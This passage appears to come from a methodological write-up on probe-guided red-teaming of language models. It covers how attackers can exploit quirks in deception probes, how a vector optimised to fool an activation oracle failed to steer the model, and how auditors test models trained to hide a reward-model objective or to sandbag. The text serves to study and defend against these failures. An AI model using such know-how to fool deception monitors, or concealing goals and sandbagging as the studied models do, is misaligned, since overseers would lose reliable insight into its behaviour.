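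How much one round of retraining helps depends on whether the correction carries over to other forms of the same error. Kale and Vishwanath tested whether training on look-alikes in one format protected against look-alikes in two others, though they didn't retrain on an attacker's finds. In familiar applications, false alarms fell from 95% to 11% in the format used for training, but only from 92% to 49% in the others. An attacker that had lost one shortcut could therefore still use a similar one.

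The examples an attacker finds are also a narrow sample. Alfano and colleagues trained one probe only on traces from their red-teaming campaign and another on a mixture of campaign, deployment and vendor traces, using about the same number of chunks for each. On deployment and vendor traces, the campaign-only probe scored 0.698 and the mixed probe 0.836, on the same scale as before. On campaign traces, the mixed probe scored only 0.007 lower than the campaign-only probe. Retraining should therefore add the attacker's examples to a broad training set, not replace that set with them.

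The judge's mistakes become more harmful when testers retrain the probe on its labels. If the judge misses a real failure and calls the alarm false, the retrained probe learns to ignore failures of that kind. The chunks that were labelled harmless but seemed harmful on inspection could have this effect, so someone needs to read the examples the attacker finds before adding them to the training data.

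Continuously refitting the probe helps less here than when developers train the target model itself. Refitting also changes what a score means, so testers have to rescore old inputs before comparing them with new ones.

### Several probes, with some held out

If two probes each raise false alarms on 5% of harmless texts and their errors are independent, both fire on only 0.25% of those texts, so an attacker would find it much harder to trigger both. But probes trained on the same examples can learn the same shortcuts. When they do, a text that falsely triggers one tends to trigger the others.

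Averaging their scores has the same limitation. If k probes have errors of variance σ² and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging five probes cuts the error variance to a fifth if their errors are independent, but only to 92% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Kale and Vishwanath's usual probe was already an average over five training runs with different random starting points, and it flagged 80% of clean twins.

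Using different kinds of classifier didn't help much either. Three classifiers trained on the usual data flagged 98%, 95% and 81% of the look-alikes in familiar applications. The third read only the text, not the activations. If those rates applied to a single model, at least 74% of look-alikes would trigger all three. After training on the matched data, the text classifier flagged only 4%.

A held-out probe is most useful if its training examples come from a different source or were made by a different method. One of Jao and Lampinen's behaviour probes, for example, apparently learned the writing style of one model. If the attacker's probe has done the same, a held-out probe trained on pairs that don't differ in that style is less likely to respond to the same text.

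If testers reserve one kind of pair for a held-out probe, the probe that guides the attacker will probably be worse, because the behaviour probe that transferred best in Jao and Lampinen's tests was trained on all four kinds. The held-out probe also loses its independence if testers repeatedly use its scores to choose between attackers, since that selects for attackers that happen to fool both probes.

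## How can a probe-guided find be checked against what the target does?

Even a find that raises a held-out probe's score may leave the target's behaviour unchanged, so testers also have to check the target's replies. Further checks can then show why the score rose.

### Sample the find and a matched original

The tester sends the found input and a matched original to the target many times each, then compares the failure rates. This shows whether a failure was a fluke, and whether the target fails just as often without the attacker's changes. The original must ask the target for the same thing as the found input. Otherwise the comparison has the same flaw as *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, where many rewrites turned a role-play into a request for advice.

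One reply per input is an unreliable guide to whether the target fails. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single reply would get a different safety label from the majority of 20 replies for about 7.5% of prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of the failure rate settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

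That many samples can be enough for common failures but not for rare ones. If all n replies are harmless, the failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because a target with that failure rate would produce n harmless replies in a row 5% of the time.

| Harmless replies in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

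If an input makes the chatbot lie about the car once in 50 replies, a test of 20 replies has about a two-in-three chance of containing no lie. The tester may then record a real failure as a probe-only hit.

Failure rates this low may be common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When the model always chose the most probable token, a judge model found harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, the judge had found at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

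Showing that a find raises the failure rate takes more work than showing that the target can fail. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 5%, a tester needs about 280 replies to each of the two inputs, and for a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, about 2,900 to each. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that the number of labelled replies needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate.

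Angell and colleagues cut this cost by sampling from a version of the target that they have steered towards harmful answers, then correcting for the steering:

estimated failure rate = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge finds reply x harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the original target writes x, and q(x) is the probability that the steered version does. A harmful reply that steering made 1,000 times more likely therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the target's weights, and it can underestimate the rate if the steered version rarely fails the way the target does.

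### Judge the replies blind, and check the judge

The judge should not see the probe scores or be told which replies came from the find. A judge told that the deception probe fired may label a vague answer a lie, and the probe score would then influence the verdict meant to check it. Testers can prevent this by shuffling the replies from the find together with the other set.

Shuffling doesn't help if the judge makes more mistakes on one kind of conversation. The share of replies it flags is

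flagged share = p·t + (1 − p)·f

where p is the true failure rate, t is the share of real failures the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. Suppose the chatbot never lies, but f is 1% after the story about an honest dealer and 4% after the one about a crooked dealer. In 300 replies to each, the judge will flag about 3 and 12, which looks like a fourfold rise in lying.

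People therefore need to label some of the responses too. Results from two such checks differ widely. For *ARES* (2026), three security researchers reviewed 100 random prompt-response pairs from an automated red-teaming run. Their labels matched the judge's for every response it had labelled safe and for 96% of those it had labelled unsafe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies to jailbreak attempts, all of which the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judge models did little better than chance. These replies are harder to judge than a random sample because one judge had flagged them all as harmful, but the same is true of the finds that a red-team attacker reports. Testers should therefore validate the judge on replies to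 the attacker's finds instead of relying on its accuracy on ordinary text.

The study suggests multiplying an attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. In one comparison, this moved an attack called Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N tries many small variations on a prompt, and each one is another chance for the judge to wrongly flag a harmless reply. A vote among several judge models can't replace human labels, because on some behaviours the judges were almost unanimous and wrong.

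These errors also matter for Angell and colleagues' 74.0% figure, because they used StrongREJECT as their judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of safe prompts will have at least one flagged reply after 10,000 samples. Some of the rise from 1.6% could therefore come from the judge's errors. The wrongly credited wins in Liu and colleagues' experiments are another reason to read flagged replies before counting them.

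### Compare with inputs chosen without the probe

Suppose the attacker reports its 200 highest-scoring inputs, and 30 of them raise the failure rate. The confirmed share is p = 30/200 = 15%. A standard 95% interval for a share, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with n = 200 and z = 1.96, which gives about 11% to 21%. The other 170 finds are unconfirmed. They are not all probe-only hits, since some may cause failures too rare for the test to detect.

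A confirmed share of 15% doesn't show whether the probe helped, because the attacker might have done as well without it. To find out, testers can check another 200 of the attacker's inputs chosen at random, much as Jao and Lampinen did with their random-selection searches. If 10 of those raise the failure rate (5%), the probe's picks beat random selection by 10 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 to 16. If 24 do (12%), the advantage is 3 points, with an interval of about −4 to 10, and the probe may have contributed nothing. Checking a further 200 inputs chosen by a model that reads only the text would show whether the activations added anything beyond what was visible in the conversation.

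Testing many finds also produces false confirmations. If each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a rise in failures where there is none, about 10 of 200 useless finds will pass. Testers can remove most of these by retesting every find that passed, using new samples. The new samples also give fairer estimates of the failure rates, since some finds passed the first test partly by luck.

The interval of 11% to 21% assumes 200 independent finds. If the attacker wrote 20 versions of each of ten stories, the evidence may be closer to ten finds than to 200. Attackers often settle on one strategy, as they did in Blandfort and Graham's tests, so testers should count strategies as well as inputs.

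### Score the find with a held-out probe

A held-out probe can show whether the attacker has exploited a quirk of the probe it was following. If the failure rate is unchanged and only the attacker's probe responds, the attacker has probably exploited a quirk. If both probes respond, the target may be representing something related to deception, or the two probes may share an error.

Before relying on either probe, testers can check how much of its accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, where the labels are random. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

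selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a deception probe classifies 95% of examples correctly. If the same kind of probe gets 60% right with random labels, the selectivity is 35 points. If it gets 93% right with random labels, the selectivity is only 2 points, and the high accuracy is weak evidence about the activations.

A probe can have high selectivity and still rely on a surface cue. For example, one that detects talk of swindlers can score well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would pass this check.

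### Remove parts of the input

To learn which part of a find raises the score and which part changes the behaviour, testers can remove the parts one at a time. Suppose the attacker's find contains both the dealer story and a sales target for the chatbot to meet, with these results:

| Input | Probe score | Lies in 300 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Story and sales target | 0.91 | 36 |
| Sales target only | 0.38 | 35 |
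| Story only | 0.89 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.35 | 1 |

The full input is a confirmed hit, but the sales target caused the lies and the story only raised the probe's score. The attacker found a real failure by luck, and if it used the same score again, it would find more stories instead of more sales targets. A tester who ran only the full input and the plain question would have wrongly concluded that the probe led the attacker to the failure.

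Deleting a passage also changes the length and flow of the text, so it is better to replace the passage with neutral text of similar length. Testers should try several replacements, because a single one may change the behaviour just by its wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could alter its failure rate by several orders of magnitude.

### Change the activations directly

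Removing text changes many activations at once. A causal test changes only the part of the activation vector that the probe reads, then measures the behaviour. If d is the probe's direction scaled to length 1 and h is the activation vector, the tester can add the direction or remove it:

- *adding*: h′ = h + α·d, where α sets the strength
- *removing*: h′ = h − (d·h)·d, which leaves nothing along d for a probe to read

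For a confirmed hit, removing the direction while the target answers the found input is more informative than adding it. If the target then lies no more often than it does on the matched original, the direction contributed to the lies. A probe-only hit has no extra failures to remove, so the tester can only add the direction and see whether failures appear.

Any strong enough change to the activations will alter behaviour, so the test needs controls. Tiwari and colleagues used random latents as one control, and counted a changed answer only if it was still valid. Sadeghi and Becker matched side effects by measuring how much each direction changed the model's next-token probabilities after neutral sentences.

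#### What a positive result leaves open

If the intervention changes behaviour and the controls do not, the direction can affect the target's output, but the change may not be the one the probe's name suggests. When Tiwari and colleagues removed latents that both the probe and the model relied on, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model had been instructed to deceive, and removing the latents did not make it more honest, since its accuracy did not rise above the original 40%.

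A positive result also doesn't rule out probe-only hits, because the dealer story could raise the probe's score through a part of the direction that doesn't affect lying.

#### What a null result leaves open

If behaviour stays the same, the direction may be irrelevant, or the test may have been too weak. Jayabahu gives an example of how to report such a result. With the model that lied to every rival, adding a direction for the true answer produced no truthful replies in 1,000 attempts at any of four strengths. This limits the effect to at most 0.3 percentage points under those conditions. But the largest push was only 8.6% of the typical length of the activation vector. The model's truthfulness was also 0% before the direction was added, so the test could detect only a rise.

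A null result may also mean that the tester steered along the wrong direction. The best direction for detection is usually not the best for steering, so the tester should run a second test using the difference between the two groups' average activations. For sentiment, some directions between the detection direction and that difference had an effect 27–56% stronger than the difference itself, though the advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts.

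The measured effect of steering also depends on the choice of prompts. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards saying they didn't know the answer. This raised the share of such replies by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the models had been giving varied wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where they kept repeating the same wrong answer. Testing only the second kind of question would have made the steering direction look almost useless.

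Adding and removing a direction can also give different results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that a probe could detect errors on medical questions, but steering failed to correct them. The probe's confidence about a question did not correlate with how much steering helped (r = −0.002). Yet erasing the signal that the probe read lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so the signal was more than a by-product.

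### A vector that convinced the reader but not the model

*Dreaming Vectors*, a project of about 20 hours, examined whether a vector optimised to convince an activation oracle also steers the model, Gemma 2 9B. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations.

*Dreaming Vectors* starts from random noise and uses gradient descent to adjust a vector v until the oracle gives a chosen answer with about 99% probability. For example, the oracle has to answer "Bird" when asked which group of animals the model is thinking about. The quantity to minimise is

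max(0, L − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²

where L is the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen answer, and the second term keeps the vector's length close to 1. The experimenter then multiplied the vector by 300, added it to Gemma's activations and asked for five animals. Without the vector, Gemma listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With it, Gemma listed five birds.

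The experimenter next searched for a vector that would work on the oracle while changing Gemma as little as possible. The search penalised the average squared change in Gemma's last-layer activations on neutral prompts. The new vector worked equally well on the oracle but caused a change of 1.5, compared with 52 for the first vector. With the new vector, Gemma listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the strength, Gemma began repeating itself but still named no birds. All three runs of the search showed the same pattern.

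The oracle therefore gave the same answer for a vector that steered the model and one that didn't. This is only one counterexample, though a clear one, and the penalty pushed the search toward it. That makes it more like an attacker told to fool the probe than one that fools it by accident. The experimenter also inserted the vector directly into the activations, and it is unknown whether any text could produce it.

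The vectors made without the penalty are closer to ordinary probe-guided search. Some steered Gemma towards sycophancy or towards assuming the user was a man, though the latter worked only with the sign reversed. A vector for owls had no effect. The experimenter estimated, without measurements or a blind judge, that most of the examples worked about 40% of the time. Nearly all the vectors were almost perpendicular to those made by the usual method of contrasting examples, and the contrast vectors also convinced the oracle. A direction that differs from the standard one is therefore not necessarily fake.

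### Calibrate on planted behaviours

On an ordinary target, nobody knows how many failures the attacker missed. Testers can estimate this on a model that researchers have trained to misbehave in a known way. In 2025, Marks and colleagues used a model trained to favour whatever its reward model (the model that scores answers during training) would rate highly, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

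Testers could check a probe-guided attacker in the same way. They would run it against a model with a planted failure and count the finds that trigger the failure and the known triggers it misses. They would then run it against a copy of the model from before the failure was planted. If that copy doesn't have the failure, any find that raises the probe's score there is a probe-only hit. Jao and Lampinen list validation on planted objectives as future work, along with steering the target along their probe's direction.

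Harmless decoys make this a stricter test because they can expose a probe's false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, meaning hiding abilities during tests. The three harmless models could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Deception probes correctly pointed to one of the two sandbagging models, but the harmless models' habits also caused false alarms. Before it was allowed to train the models, the team classified only one of the five correctly.

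The control can also be in the questions. For *Telling FIBS*, the researchers also asked each model about hidden goals it didn't have.

Results on planted behaviours may not carry over to failures that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models using seven training methods, and matched the models on how often they showed the quirks. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in these models, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating their outputs. The researchers didn't test linear probes, but they recommend testing any method on models made in many ways.

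Planting a behaviour may also leave unnatural traces in the activations, which would make the behaviour too easy for a probe to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that earlier work seldom checked for this. Marks and colleagues, for example, reported how often their model showed the planted behaviour but not how natural its activations were.

### Is a raised score without a failure an early warning?

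Suppose a find raises the probe's deception score, but the target tells no lies in 300 replies. On one view, the find is worthless because the testers were looking for failures, and it may even do harm by wasting their time. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave an investigating agent a tool that steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

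On the opposing, early-warning view, the score rises before the behaviour appears because the target has moved closer to failing. Jao and Lampinen trained their probes to give this kind of warning. Angell and colleagues' rewordings also show how close a failure can be. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes at an estimated rate of about 1 in 8 million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the rate was 28%. A tester who sampled only the original wording would have called the question safe. But the researchers didn't measure whether a probe could identify which safe-looking questions had a dangerous rewording nearby, which the early-warning view depends on.

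The two views predict different results if testers treat the find and its matched original in the same way.

| Test | If the score is an early warning | If the score is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue both conversations without following the probe | More failures after the find | About as many failures after each |
| Raise the stakes, for instance by giving the chatbot a sales target | The failure rate rises more for the find | It rises about equally for both |
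| Take more samples | A low but higher failure rate appears for the find | The rates stay about equal |

Almost any conversation may end in a failure given enough turns and pressure, so a failure after the find proves little without a comparison to the matched original. Testers should also fix the number of turns and samples in advance, so that defenders of the early-warning view can't keep asking for one more turn.

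Testers can check a value probe's prediction by continuing the conversation many times, computing the discounted sum of judge scores for each continuation, and comparing the average with the probe's score. An average near zero would be evidence against treating that find as an early warning. An ordinary deception probe does not predict this sum, so a high score from it is weaker evidence of a later failure.

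Until someone runs these tests, it is best to record the find as unconfirmed. If the tests show no difference from the original, testers can drop the find as a lead and use it as a harmless example when they retrain the probe.

### What a report should state

A reader can judge a claim that a probe helped to find failures only if the report gives at least:

- the target's version, the probe's training data, layer and threshold, and how the attacker used the score
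- how many inputs the attacker tried, how many it reported as finds, and how many distinct strategies they represent
- the number of replies sampled for each find and each matched original, with the failures in both
- the confirmed share with its interval, and the same figures for inputs chosen at random and by text alone
- the highest failure rate that the samples leave plausible for the unconfirmed finds
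- what the judge could see, and its error rates on replies to the finds that people also labelled
- the held-out probe's scores, and for any causal test, the strength of the change, its side effects and the result for a random direction
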